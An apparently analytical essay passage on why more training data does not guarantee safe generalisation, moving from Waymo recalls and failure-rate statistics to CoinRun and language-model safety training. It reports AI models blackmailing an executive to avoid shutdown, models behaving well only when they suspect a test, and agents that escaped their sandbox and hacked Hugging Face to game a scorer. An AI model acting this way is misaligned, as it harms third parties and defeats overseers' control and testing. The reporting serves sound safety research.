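The problem continued after the correction. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus that was picking up children and sent a remote worker a query about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by accident investigators at the National Transportation Safety Board, adds that five other vehicles also passed the bus. The car had been right to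 stop, and consulting a person made the outcome worse.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had fixed the defect. Most of the violations it was examining came after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

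### Floods, closed lanes and hidden police officers

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a 40 mph road detected floodwater that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. The car had recognised the hazard, so the fault was in how it responded. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the interim remedy was to keep cars away from places and weather in which fast roads were likely to flood.

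In June Waymo recalled 3,871 driving systems because cars could enter closed construction zones on freeways and continue at speed. As an interim remedy, Waymo again restricted where the cars could go, according to NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026). The problem returned in the autumn, with eight incidents involving closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi*. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026) reports that the state considered them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then withdrew from freeways nationwide.

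Another recall that month concerned police officers directing traffic by hand. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026) traces it to a collision in which a car followed an officer's directions until something briefly hid the officer from view. People know that an officer who is hidden for a moment is still there.

Keeping driverless cars off flooded roads and freeways removes difficult situations from deployment, so the existing training data covers a larger share of the situations that remain. A taxi company can do this because its service is still useful on ordinary streets. But a system built to do work beyond human ability would lose its purpose if it were restricted to familiar work.

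### What a spotless record proves

Suppose a car has driven n miles without a fatal crash, and let p be its unknown chance of one in any mile. A spotless record is compatible with p being zero, but also with p being small and the car having been lucky. Statisticians usually rule out values of p that would make such luck less likely than 5%. The calculation goes as follows:

1. The chance of n miles without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ.
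2. The largest p that the record leaves open satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.
3. Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.
4. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. If engineers test a car on 1,000 stopped school buses and it waits properly for all of them, its failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000. At that rate, a fleet that met 2,000 stopped buses a day would fail about six times a day.

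Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock applied this reasoning to deaths in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the RAND Corporation, a research institute. American drivers were then causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars were no worse, a developer would need

n ≈ 3 ÷ (1.09 / 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about twelve and a half years.

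Waymo's 271.3 million miles come close to that number, but people have died in crashes involving its cars. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* (2026) describes one from September 2025, in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and was hit by another car, whose driver fled. Waymo's car may have done nothing wrong, but the death still counts in the comparison because the human rate includes deaths regardless of fault. With one death in the record, the upper bound rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and the required distance to about 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles if the true rate were the same as the human one. Waymo says that it has not driven far enough to draw conclusions about deaths alone. Its claim about serious injuries is much better supported because such crashes are more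 common.

### How much remains unseen

The 3/n bound concerns a failure that somebody has already defined and looked for. Developers also want to know how often a car will meet a kind of situation that is missing from its records altogether. I. J. Good published a simple way to estimate this in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing, with whom he had broken codes during the war. The Good-Turing estimate is

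chance that the next situation is of a new kind ≈ N₁ / n

where n is the number of situations recorded so far and N₁ is the number of kinds that appear among them exactly once. If a fleet has recorded 1,000,000 situations, and 40,000 kinds have turned up only once, the chance that the next situation is new is about 4%.

This works because a situation removed at random from the records can stand in for the next one on the road. The removed situation has no match among the remaining records only if its kind appeared exactly once, which has probability N₁/n. The next situation on the road has about the same chance of matching nothing in the records, so a developer can use N₁/n to estimate 1 − C, the uncovered share of deployment, without knowing what the missing situations are.

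The answer depends on how people sort situations into kinds. San Francisco's outage contained thousands of familiar situations if all dark traffic lights count as one kind, but nearly everything is new if each combination of junction, weather and surrounding traffic is a separate kind. This is the limerick problem again, and the formula doesn't determine which way of sorting is relevant to safety. The formula also estimates only how often new situations will come up, and a car may handle most of them well.

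### When the future comes from somewhere else

Both formulas assume that past and future situations come from the same source, like balls drawn from one bag. The 3/n bound also assumes that every trial has the same chance of failure and that one trial does not affect another.

These conditions have repeatedly failed to hold for driverless cars. The August 2025 software changed the chance of failure at school buses, so correct stops by earlier versions no longer set a limit on that chance. Waymo's safety figures combine many software releases, which makes them a sensible measure of the service's benefit so far but a weaker guide to the next release. Moving onto freeways changed the situations the cars faced. A single fire affected all 829 cars in the San Francisco outage, so they were not independent trials.

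A system that takes on new kinds of work breaks the assumption more severely. Suppose a chemistry assistant has answered n routine questions without a serious error. Its developer now lets it design molecules of a sort nobody has made, and such designs will be a share ε of its future work. The record supports a bound of 3/n for the routine questions but none for the designs, where the failure rate could in principle be anything up to 1. The best guarantee available is

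overall failure rate ≤ (1 − ε) · 3/n + ε · 1

With a million clean answers and ε equal to 1%, the first term is about 0.0003% and the second is 1%. Another nine million routine answers would shrink the first term to a tenth and leave the second unchanged. The assistant may still do very well at designs, but showing that would take tests of designs or some other reason to expect its skill to carry over.

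This problem is milder for driverless cars entering a new city, because people have driven there for a century and left a record of what can happen.

### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

Language models raise the same statistical problem, since a developer may test a model on thousands of requests and then release it to answer billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at the AI company Anthropic, proposed a way to use the smaller set of requests to predict rare behaviors in the larger one.

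An ordinary test records whether the model misbehaved on each request. Their method instead uses the probability of misbehaviour on each request, which they call the elicitation probability. A model can answer the same request differently each time, so a request that produced a safe answer in the test may still have, say, a one-in-a-million chance of producing a dangerous one. Researchers can often calculate such small chances from the probabilities the model assigns to words, and they can estimate larger ones by repeating the request many times.

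To make the forecast, researchers convert each elicitation probability p into a score, s = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of requests scoring above s falls roughly along a straight line as s increases. Researchers fit that line to the few worst requests in a small sample, those with the highest scores, and extend it to the number of requests expected in use.

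Suppose, for illustration, that the worst of 1,000 test requests has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing dangerous instructions, and the tenth worst has a 1 in a million chance. The tenth worst of 1,000 requests is roughly as bad as the worst of 100. So if p is the worst request's chance of producing dangerous instructions, going from 100 requests to 1,000 divides −ln p by 1.5, from 13.8 to 9.2. If this trend continues, three more tenfold increases would divide it by 1.5 three more times, to about 2.7. The worst of a million requests would then produce dangerous instructions about 6.5% of the time, even though the original test would almost certainly have found nothing wrong.

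Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts against larger samples. They could predict how several kinds of undesirable behaviour would emerge, including help with dangerous chemical synthesis and attempts to gain power, across up to a thousand times as many requests as they had used to make the forecast. This improves on the 3/n bound, which doesn't use information from near misses. A developer can use such a forecast to identify a problem before the first failure and correct it before release.

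The forecast still assumes that requests after deployment come from the same distribution as those in the test, and that the straight line continues past the observed data. The first assumption fails when people look for harmful requests, or when a developer gives a model new tools or new kinds of work.

### Rare events that are not harmless

If an event happens once in 10 million miles, a person who drives 12,000 miles a year would encounter it about once in 830 years. Waymo's fleet was already driving about two million miles a week in 2025, so it would encounter the same event about every five weeks.

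None of these formulas includes the damage an event would do. The usual way to include it is to multiply the probability of each kind of failure by the damage it would cause and add up the results. A failure that is a thousand times rarer than another but does ten thousand times the damage then contributes ten times as much to the total. A low failure rate therefore gives limited reassurance when a developer has no good estimate of the damage.

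Rare conditions can also make an ordinary failure worse. A stopped car is a nuisance on a quiet afternoon, but the outage that stopped cars in San Francisco also increased the need for clear streets. In comments to the state regulator filed by SFMTA, the city's transport agency, city agencies said driverless cars had directly affected the fire department's response on three occasions. The surge in requests also slowed Waymo's hotline for emergency crews, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raised the possibility of hundreds of frozen cars during an earthquake, flood or fire. A serious earthquake could cut power and phone connections just when ambulances need the roads.

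The school-bus failures posed a different danger because most cars that pass a stopped bus hit nobody, so even many violations may not show up in crash statistics. In one of the 19 violations that Austin's school district recorded, a student was crossing the street when the car started moving. Waymo had time to correct its software afterwards, but developers would not have that chance after an irreversible failure.

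## CoinRun: an agent that learned the wrong goal

Goal misgeneralisation is the competent pursuit of a wrong goal, unlike the failure of the Waymo car that drove on into floodwater, which handled a hazard badly. Researchers have shown it clearly in CoinRun, a simple video game where anyone can see whether the player has collected the coin and a failure means only a lost game. A program generates the levels, so developers can train an agent on as many as they like. If the number and variety of examples alone could prevent this kind of failure, they should do so here.

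### Running past the coin

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game CoinRun to test how well agents (programs that choose actions) cope with levels they have not trained on. The player starts at the far left of a level, and the only coin lies at the far right, beyond monsters and other obstacles. Hitting an obstacle ends the level, and only the coin brings a reward. The paper reports that agents given enough levels and training time learned to play almost perfectly on all CoinRun levels, as the objection predicts.

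In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) used reinforcement learning to train an agent on 100,000 of these levels. The agent tried out actions, and training made the ones that led to reward more likely. The researchers then moved the coin to a random place that the agent could reach. The agent still dodged the obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

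Let R be the intended reward, which is 1 for reaching the coin, and let R′ be a reward of 1 for reaching the end of the level. Every training level had its coin at the end, so

R = R′ on all 100,000 training levels

and practice on those levels could not show which of the two mattered. The levels differed in layout and difficulty but never in where the coin was. Koch and colleagues admit that it may seem unreasonable to expect the agent to pick out the coin under these conditions. They reply that realistic tasks probably have such look-alikes too, meaning goals that match the intended one throughout training and may later separate from it.

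Counting coins makes the agent look better than it was. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment and found that the agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels, but a crude program that only moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.50%. The trained agent's small advantage may come from being better at avoiding monsters. At the AI laboratory DeepMind, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found that their agent earned almost the same reward when they made the coin invisible, so it had been collecting coins by accident.

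The exact goal the agent had learned is harder to identify. One part of Koch and colleagues' agent chose actions and another predicted future reward. The predictions were highest near the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was visible. But when the researchers let the agent pass through that wall, it kept going right all 114 times it got there. The part that chose actions had learned something closer to "move right" than "reach the wall", so the same training had produced a different substitute for the intended goal in each part. Moving the coin happens to distinguish the intended goal from both substitutes, but in a more complicated task, a developer might rule out one substitute and leave another in place.

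Sometimes the training data does not even determine which behaviour is right. Koch and colleagues trained another agent to find a yellow gem in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow star and a red gem. It nearly always went to the star. That is a mistake only if the developers wanted gems rather than yellow things, and the training levels are consistent with both goals.

### Many levels and revealing levels

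Koch and colleagues then trained more agents with the coin placed at random in 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of levels. Even at 2%, or about 2,000 levels in 100,000, far fewer agents ran past the coin to the end. The paper shows the failure rates only in a chart. A commenter on jbkjr and Langosco's forum post about the same results, *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (2021), read the chart as showing that 2% cut these failures to about a third. The commenter also noticed that agents died or got stuck more often when more coins were placed at random, so the overall improvement was somewhat smaller.

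DeepMind's version of the experiment used about 100 million levels, a thousand times as many. With the coin always at the end, the agent still learned to run to the end. The clips in *coinrun videos* show it running there and earning nothing when time runs out. Shah and colleagues then trained a new agent with the coin at varying positions in the last fifth of each level. This agent went after coins anywhere, including in the first four-fifths, where it had never encountered one. Once the training data separated the coin from the end of the level, it did not have to cover every position for the agent to generalise well.

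Some arithmetic shows why the number of levels matters so little. Suppose a share α of training levels are revealing, meaning that the intended goal and its look-alike require different behaviour there. Ignore deaths, and suppose that an agent that always runs right hits the coin by accident in a share q of the revealing levels. Then

average score of an agent that seeks the coin = 1

average score of an agent that runs right = (1 − α) + α · q

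and the difference is α · (1 − q). The total number of levels does not appear in the formula. If α is zero, both agents score the same after a hundred levels or a hundred million. If α is 2% and q is 55%, the coin-seeking agent scores 0.9 percentage points more, which seems to have been enough of a difference for training to act on in CoinRun.

A defender of the objection could answer that CoinRun is artificial. One program placed every coin by one rule, but nobody arranges the web like that, so a large collection of human-made data probably includes many revealing examples by accident. This is a fair point, since drawings reached CLIP's training data without anyone at OpenAI having to decide that drawings mattered. But it applies only to look-alikes that some examples in the data already distinguish.

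### Differences that nobody thought to include

Shah and colleagues' Monster Gridworld shows how easily developers can miss a relevant difference. An agent moves around a grid, gaining a point for each apple and losing one whenever a monster catches it. It can also pick up shields, which earn no points. When a monster hits a shielded agent, the monster and the shield disappear.

The researchers trained one agent in games of 25 steps and tested it in games of 200. Monsters are almost always present in the first 25 steps, so collecting shields is sensible. Later in the game, trained agents have often destroyed every monster, which makes shields useless. This agent kept collecting them anyway and so picked up fewer apples. Agents trained in games of 100 steps did not have this problem and behaved almost exactly like agents trained in games of 200.

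The game was the same but lasted longer, so the agent's own success led it into an unfamiliar situation. The training data included some evidence against the wrong goal, since apples earned points and shields never did. But an agent that overvalued shields still did well in 25 steps, so training did little to correct it.

More varied training data fixed the problem in both games, and Shah and colleagues call it a natural approach to goal misgeneralisation. They think the main difficulty is anticipating all the relevant kinds of variety before deployment. They imagine an AI assistant that learned to arrange a woman's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, when she usually met friends in restaurants. The goals "book a restaurant" and "arrange what she prefers" then led to the same bookings. During the pandemic she prefers video calls, and an assistant with the first goal might try to talk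 her out of them. They list other conditions that stay fixed throughout training, such as the absence of a major world war. Developers could simulate changes in some of these conditions, but only if they thought of them. Developers who broaden the safety training of language models also have to choose which situations to add.

Shah and colleagues designed many of their examples to produce goal misgeneralisation, so the examples show that it can happen but are little evidence of how often it does.

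Another approach is to generate several possible goals and ask a person to choose. Armstrong and colleagues tried this in CoinRun. Their program examined new levels without receiving any reward there and produced two candidate goals, corresponding to reaching the end and getting the coin. A person could then pick the right one from a pair of pictures. After further training on that goal, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. The company behind the paper was promoting its own proprietary method and tested it on only one game. The agent also needed access to levels with the coin moved, and a person who knew which goal was right.

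### Searching for the revealing levels

Training itself can do some of the searching. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied methods that look for levels where the agent does worse than it could. They measure this with regret:

regret = best possible score on a level − the agent's score on that level

In one of the games, a mouse searches a maze for cheese that is usually in the top-left corner. If the mouse has learned to go to the corner, it scores 1 when the cheese is there. The best possible score is also 1, so regret, the gap between the two, is zero. When the cheese is somewhere else, the mouse may score 0 where 1 was possible, and regret is 1. Searching for high regret can therefore find levels that expose the wrong goal without anyone having to identify that goal first. Searching for low scores would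 work less well, because some mazes have no solution. Every agent scores 0 on those, but the best possible score is also 0, so regret is zero and a search for high regret skips them.

Training then goes roughly as follows:

1. Generate a batch of levels and estimate the agent's regret on each.
2. Keep the levels with the highest regret in a store of limited size.
3. Train the agent on levels from the store and update their regret.
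4. Repeat. Stronger versions also make small random changes to stored levels and keep the results that have high regret.

Suppose 1% of levels are revealing and the program generates 10,000. About 100 will have the cheese away from the corner. If the store holds 200 levels and the mouse fails on all 100, they all go into the store and make up half of what the mouse trains on. As the mouse learns to find the cheese, its regret on those levels falls and other levels replace them.

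The paper also proves why this should work better than ordinary training, which aims for a high average score. If scores run from 0 to 1, an agent that fails on every revealing level loses at most α from its average. Training rarely finds the best agent, so suppose it stops within a small distance ε of the best average. If α is no larger than ε, training can stop at an agent with the wrong goal. Training that minimises the worst regret avoids this problem. An ideal agent would have zero regret on every level, so an agent within ε of that ideal has regret of at most ε on each one. Its average regret in deployment is then also at most ε, however common the revealing levels become, as long as the generator could have produced them.

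In experiments on three maze games, agents given ordinary training learned the wrong goal until revealing levels made up about 10% of the total in two games and 1% in the third. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' strongest method worked at every nonzero share they tested, down to 0.001%, or one level in 100,000. But it had an unusual advantage, since a separate program solved each maze and supplied the exact best possible score.

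Without that program, the researchers had to estimate the best possible score on a level from the agent's highest score on that level so far. Methods using this estimate were less reliable. In the most complex game, the mouse collects keys to open chests, and it rarely gets a high score on a revealing level by chance. The estimate was therefore too low, so the agent's regret looked smaller than it was, and one of these methods did worse than ordinary training.

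The search failed when there were no revealing levels to find. The method with random changes could still succeed, but only when those changes could create revealing levels.

### When nobody can supply the score

Abdel Sadek and colleagues state that their method needs a reliable reward on the revealing levels. This is easy to provide in a maze because the program stores the cheese's location. A task beyond human ability can also have a reliable reward if it comes with rules or a checker.

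The difficulty, which is Dewey's evaluation breakdown, arises when the scores are human judgements. Suppose a system drafts economic policies, and people score each draft because nobody can wait thirty years to see its effects. The developers want policies that work, but the people may give their highest scores to policies that are merely convincing. A system that has learned to be convincing then gets the best available score on every case. Its measured regret is zero even where its policies would do great harm, so the search misses the cases that the developers most need to find. The search could even make matters worse. If the system proposes a sound policy and people mark it down, its measured regret is high, so training will concentrate on that case and push the system towards the people's mistake.

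Another problem is that nobody knows the best possible score on a task beyond human ability, and the best score so far may be far below it. A search that relies on the best score so far could miss large failures, as happened with the keys and chests, even if every score it received were correct.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues are more hopeful about advanced systems. They argue that more capable AI will also be better at finding or constructing rare situations with high regret, so the method should improve as the danger grows. It seems plausible that the search would improve, but that would not provide a correct score.

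The search may also miss some wrong goals. Shah and colleagues describe a hypothetical model that has an unintended goal but knows its developers may shut it down if it misbehaves, so it acts as intended throughout training. If it could recognise every generated level as part of training, its regret would be zero on all of them, and the search would have no levels to select.

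## Safety training of language models that work as agents

Developers increasingly use language models as agents, giving a model a task and tools such as email or a web browser and letting it work through many steps by itself. They designed most early safety training for chatbots, which cause harm mainly through what they write, so moving a model from chats to agent work is a distribution shift. People can do most agent work themselves and can usually tell whether an agent behaved well, so they should be able to supply any examples missing from the training data.

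### Blackmail in a fictional office

In 2025 the AI company Anthropic published tests that put models in fictional ethical dilemmas. In one, a model reading a company's emails learns that it is about to be shut down and that the man arranging this is having an affair. Models from several developers, including Anthropic's Claude 4 models, sometimes used the affair to blackmail him.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes three explanations that Anthropic's researchers considered for this behaviour: the safety training might have rewarded it by accident, training for other skills might have caused it as a side effect, or the safety training might have had gaps. The researchers now think gaps were largely responsible. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chats in which the model had no tools. Such training had been enough for earlier models, which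 people mostly used for chat.

The researchers suggest that a model falls back on what it learned in pretraining when safety training does not cover a situation. Web text includes a lot of science fiction about AI systems that behave badly, so a model may treat the emails as the start of such a story. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

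If this is right, the web data that the objection relies on did cover the situation, but its many examples of an AI facing shutdown taught the wrong response and may have been part of the cause. The evidence is indirect, since better safety data could have improved behaviour whatever caused the problem. But Kutasov and colleagues also found that behaviour kept improving during later reinforcement learning, which counts against the first two explanations.

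### Adding variety and adding reasons

One of their experiments isolates the effect of breadth fairly well. The existing safety exercises covered many topics, but nearly all had the same form, in which a user makes a harmful request and the model has few or no other instructions. The researchers kept the users' requests and added tool descriptions and longer, more varied background instructions. The tools were useless for the requests, and a person was always present in the conversation, so the new exercises still looked quite unlike the blackmail test.

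Models trained on the more varied mixture improved faster on the blackmail test and two similar ones. Kutasov and colleagues call the gain "small but significant" when presenting the results, but their introduction describes the reduction in misbehaviour as substantial. The smaller claim seems safer, and it still supports the objection because the change took little effort and nobody had to write examples of blackmail.

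Other experiments changed what the model learned to say. The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 further on several datasets, whose size they counted in tokens, the word fragments that language models process. They then measured how often the model misbehaved in the three tests, which gave it chances to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Further training | Size | Misbehaviour |
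|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Scenarios much like the tests, in which the model behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, in which the model also discusses its ethical reasons | About 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million | About 1% |

The second row counts against the objection. Every training example showed an assistant refusing a temptation very similar to those in the tests, so coverage was about as good as developers could make it, yet the model still misbehaved 15% of the time. In the formula for the overall failure rate, C was close to 1 and a stayed high.

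The researchers produced the answers in the third row by giving the model extra instructions, such as to be open about its uncertainty and to leave final decisions to people. They deleted these instructions before training, so the model learned to reason that way without them.

The advice dataset in the last row differs most from the tests, because the user is tempted to break a rule and the model only gives advice. Claude wrote this dataset from sections of its constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should think and behave. It drafted a user's problem, improved the draft, wrote an answer and then rewrote the answer while referring to the relevant section. Without the final rewriting, misbehaviour was 19%, hardly better than with no further training. The quality of the answers therefore mattered far more than the choice of situations.

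A model trained on the advice also did best overall on a broader automated check of behaviour. Training on scenarios like the tests lowered the test scores but did not improve results on the broader check. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such scenarios before release, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. But in situations very different from those scenarios, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model.

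Anthropic also tried to change how models expect an AI to behave by training them on documents about the constitution and stories in which an AI behaves well, none of which targeted blackmail. In one set of experiments, this reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the benefit of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models given identical safety training can adopt different values, depending on which description of their intended character they trained on first, so models can learn different lessons from the same examples, as in CoinRun.

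A language model wrote most of this new data, but it applied a standard written by people. People can judge whether advice about a copyright dispute is sound. The results therefore show what good data can do when people know what good behaviour looks like, which is already conceded in the reply.

Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0% on the blackmail tests. Kutasov and colleagues warn that this result applies only to the tests they have. Their checks cannot rule out situations in which Claude would choose catastrophic action. Researchers at Anthropic later simulated a wider range of jobs in which a failure could do harm and still found concerning behaviour.

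### Herd's proposal to train on the decisions that matter most

Anthropic's advice data used modest dilemmas and relied on the lessons carrying over to serious ones. In January 2026 Seth Herd, a writer on AI alignment, proposed training on the serious decisions directly. His examples include whether to evade human control, how to run the world if the chance arose, and how a system should think about itself and its goals. He would also vary the context of each decision, including its length, its details and how much room the model has to reason. These exercises could be a small part of training, so they need not be expensive.

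Herd thinks "in-distribution" and "out-of-distribution" are too crude and pictures the training data as an island. His illustration is a program that learns to recognise forks:

- A lake is a gap inside the island. A program trained on forks with three and five tines meets one with four.
- A bay is surrounded by land on most sides but open on one. The program meets a fork of ordinary material and shape that has six tines.
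- The open sea is far from the data in several ways at once. The program meets a wooden fork with two tines, seen from below through a glass table.

More examples can fill gaps within the range of the training data, and a system that has learned what makes something a fork may handle those gaps without them. When a feature goes beyond its usual range, developers have to notice which feature it is and decide what the right answer is, since people may disagree about whether a six-tined object is a fork. Herd considers running the world even further from a chatbot's training, so he proposes extending the training data in that direction beforehand rather than hoping that the chatbot's good behaviour carries over.

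A map has two dimensions, but a language model represents text with thousands of numbers, and this changes the picture. Suppose a situation has d independent features and each has a 99% chance of lying within the range seen in training. The chance that all of them do is

0.99ᵈ

which is about 90% for 10 features, 37% for 100 and 0.004% for 1,000. Counted this way, almost every situation is at sea. Most of the features don't matter, as with the lighthouse keeper's limerick, so the useful question is which ones do. Herd suggests abstract qualities such as harmlessness or following instructions, and he concedes that nobody knows how to map them properly.

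A model may also learn a finer distinction than its developers wanted. For example, a model trained to be honest might learn to be honest only when someone could discover a lie. Examples that a grader can check cannot reveal this, because the model would answer them honestly either way.

Herd also warns that teaching a model what to conclude about its own goals could give developers false confidence. If they train a system for years to seek power and then briefly train it to say that it is a helpful assistant with no interest in power, a system that reasons well might notice the conflict and decide that the statement is wrong. Herd presents his proposal as one of several measures and does not claim that it would be enough.

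### Scenarios that look like tests

Developers have to invent a scenario to see what a model would do with control of a country, because they cannot give it real control. The more momentous the scenario, the more artificial it may look. A model could then learn to behave well only when it suspects a test, which would leave its behaviour in real use unchanged. Joe Carlsmith argues that developers cannot safely rehearse the most dangerous situations. If he is right, this problem is hard to avoid.

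A simple calculation shows how evaluation awareness can mislead developers. Let d now be the share of tests that a model recognises, t its rate of misbehaviour when it recognises a test, and m its rate when it takes the situation to be real. Then

measured misbehaviour = d · t + (1 − d) · m

Suppose m is 20% and the model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, so t is zero. If it recognises no tests, the measured rate is 20%. If training teaches it to recognise 90% of them, the measured rate falls to 2%, just as it would if training had cut the model's misbehaviour by 90%. In real use, the model would still misbehave 20% of the time.

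One reader replied to Herd that Anthropic had already tried his idea with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and had only made the model more aware of being tested. This is partly correct. Kutasov and colleagues confirm that Anthropic trained Sonnet 4.5 on invented scenarios similar to its tests. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, published with the model, reports that Sonnet 4.5 remarked more often on being tested as training went on, and that internal signals associated with recognising a test grew stronger.

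The invented scenarios may not have caused the rise, even though both occurred during training. Anthropic thinks the model may have been able to recognise tests near the start of this stage, in which case training may mainly have made it use that ability. The scenarios were also narrower than those Herd proposed, because they shared the structure of a few tests. Herd responded that more varied contexts might help, though he was unsure how much and regarded the episode as bad news. The episode is fair evidence against training on scenarios that closely resemble the tests, but his broader proposal remains largely untested.

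Anthropic's researchers checked whether Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested was affecting the results. They can set aside runs in which a model states that it is being tested, but a model might recognise a test without stating it. They therefore suppressed some of the model's internal signals of this recognition and repeated the tests. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, the model then mentioned being tested much less and in some cases misbehaved more, but still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models. Awareness of being tested had made Sonnet 4.5 look somewhat better behaved than it was, but much of its improvement seems to have been real.

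Other companies' models show a similar effect. OpenAI's deliberative alignment method trains a model to reason about written rules before it acts. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2025), a monthly review of research, summarises evidence that this training greatly reduced scheming, though some covert behaviour remained and part of the improvement came from models recognising that they were being tested.

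Newer models seem to recognise tests more often. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 remarked on being tested significantly more than previous models had. Internally, the model also seemed largely able to distinguish tests from real use. The company has so far found only modest effects on behaviour, but it considers the trend worth watching closely. The modest effects are somewhat reassuring about Sonnet 5, but the trend will make it harder for developers to tell whether broader training has worked on the next model.

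A model can also make the opposite mistake and treat a real situation as a test. Futurism's *Out of Alignment* quotes Anthropic's view that refusals caused by this mistake are "likely to be rare in deployment", and that a model that doubts an outlandish situation is safer than one that goes along with something harmful. This is reasonable when the safe response is to refuse, but it would be less reassuring if a model treated its actions as having no real consequences.

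### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that knew they were taking a test did real harm. OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could exploit software weaknesses, and it intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. Many of them got around both restrictions and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

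Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, investigated the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, which the test's makers had not planned.

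The agents seem to have attacked mainly to find out how the automatic scorer worked. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents gave this reason most often in their written reasoning, with the further aim of tricking the scorer or tampering with it. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that most agents already had the answer they were supposed to find, but had obtained it by cheating and believed the scorer would check how they got it. OpenAI's scorer did not check this, so the attack did not improve their scores.

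Many agents recognised that attacking another company was outside their task but went ahead anyway. One stopped for this reason, then continued when another agent told it to go. Some refused to take part. The agents' training had evidently taught them enough to identify the problem, but most of those that joined the attack did not act on that knowledge.

The agents took credentials and some private data from Hugging Face, and some then compromised part of OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data. It paused some of its training while it improved its safeguards. The damage was serious, but people stopped the agents and repaired the systems.

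### An unfamiliar situation or a learned habit

OpenAI's account supports both explanations. In its technical report, OpenAI calls the incident an "outlier scenario" that combined impossible tasks, agents that kept working for a very long time, and messages from other agents that drew them away from their goals. It adds that the message board took the models outside their typical training distribution, in which agents used an official tool to cooperate.

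But the company also reviewed that training and found much the same behaviour there. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a high score, which made such behaviour more likely in future. Over one training run that contributed to the main model behind the attack, agents tried more often to probe off-limits parts of the computer system. Agents had also occasionally improvised ways to exchange messages, and the more serious cases increased during the same run.

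The combination of circumstances was unusual, but the agents had practised most of its elements and had sometimes earned rewards for them. Their focus on the scorer also looks more like a habit than confusion, since confused agents might have done many different things, but hundreds of these agents worked on how to get a passing mark.

The habit explanation still has weak points. METR did not examine the earlier training, so the evidence for this explanation comes from OpenAI, which searched its records knowing what it hoped to find. OpenAI says only that the reinforced behaviour may have contributed. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside investigators in such cases to establish, among other things, whether they can trace the misbehaviour to particular training runs. That would test the explanation better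 than either company's or METR's reading of the agents' stated reasons.

When OpenAI later repeated the hacking test with the instructions and surrounding software it uses in ChatGPT, the models' tendency to break into other systems fell, in the largest case by a factor of more than 100. The comparison doesn't show whether this is because the models behave well in familiar settings or simply because they follow an instruction to stay within bounds.

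OpenAI's agents faced something worse than the tie between goals in CoinRun, because some exercises paid more for the wrong goal. Suppose a share k of training tasks cannot be solved as intended. An honest agent stops and scores 0 on them, while an agent that looks for forbidden routes succeeds, undetected, on a share h of them. If the two do equally well elsewhere, then

average advantage of the agent that cheats = k · h

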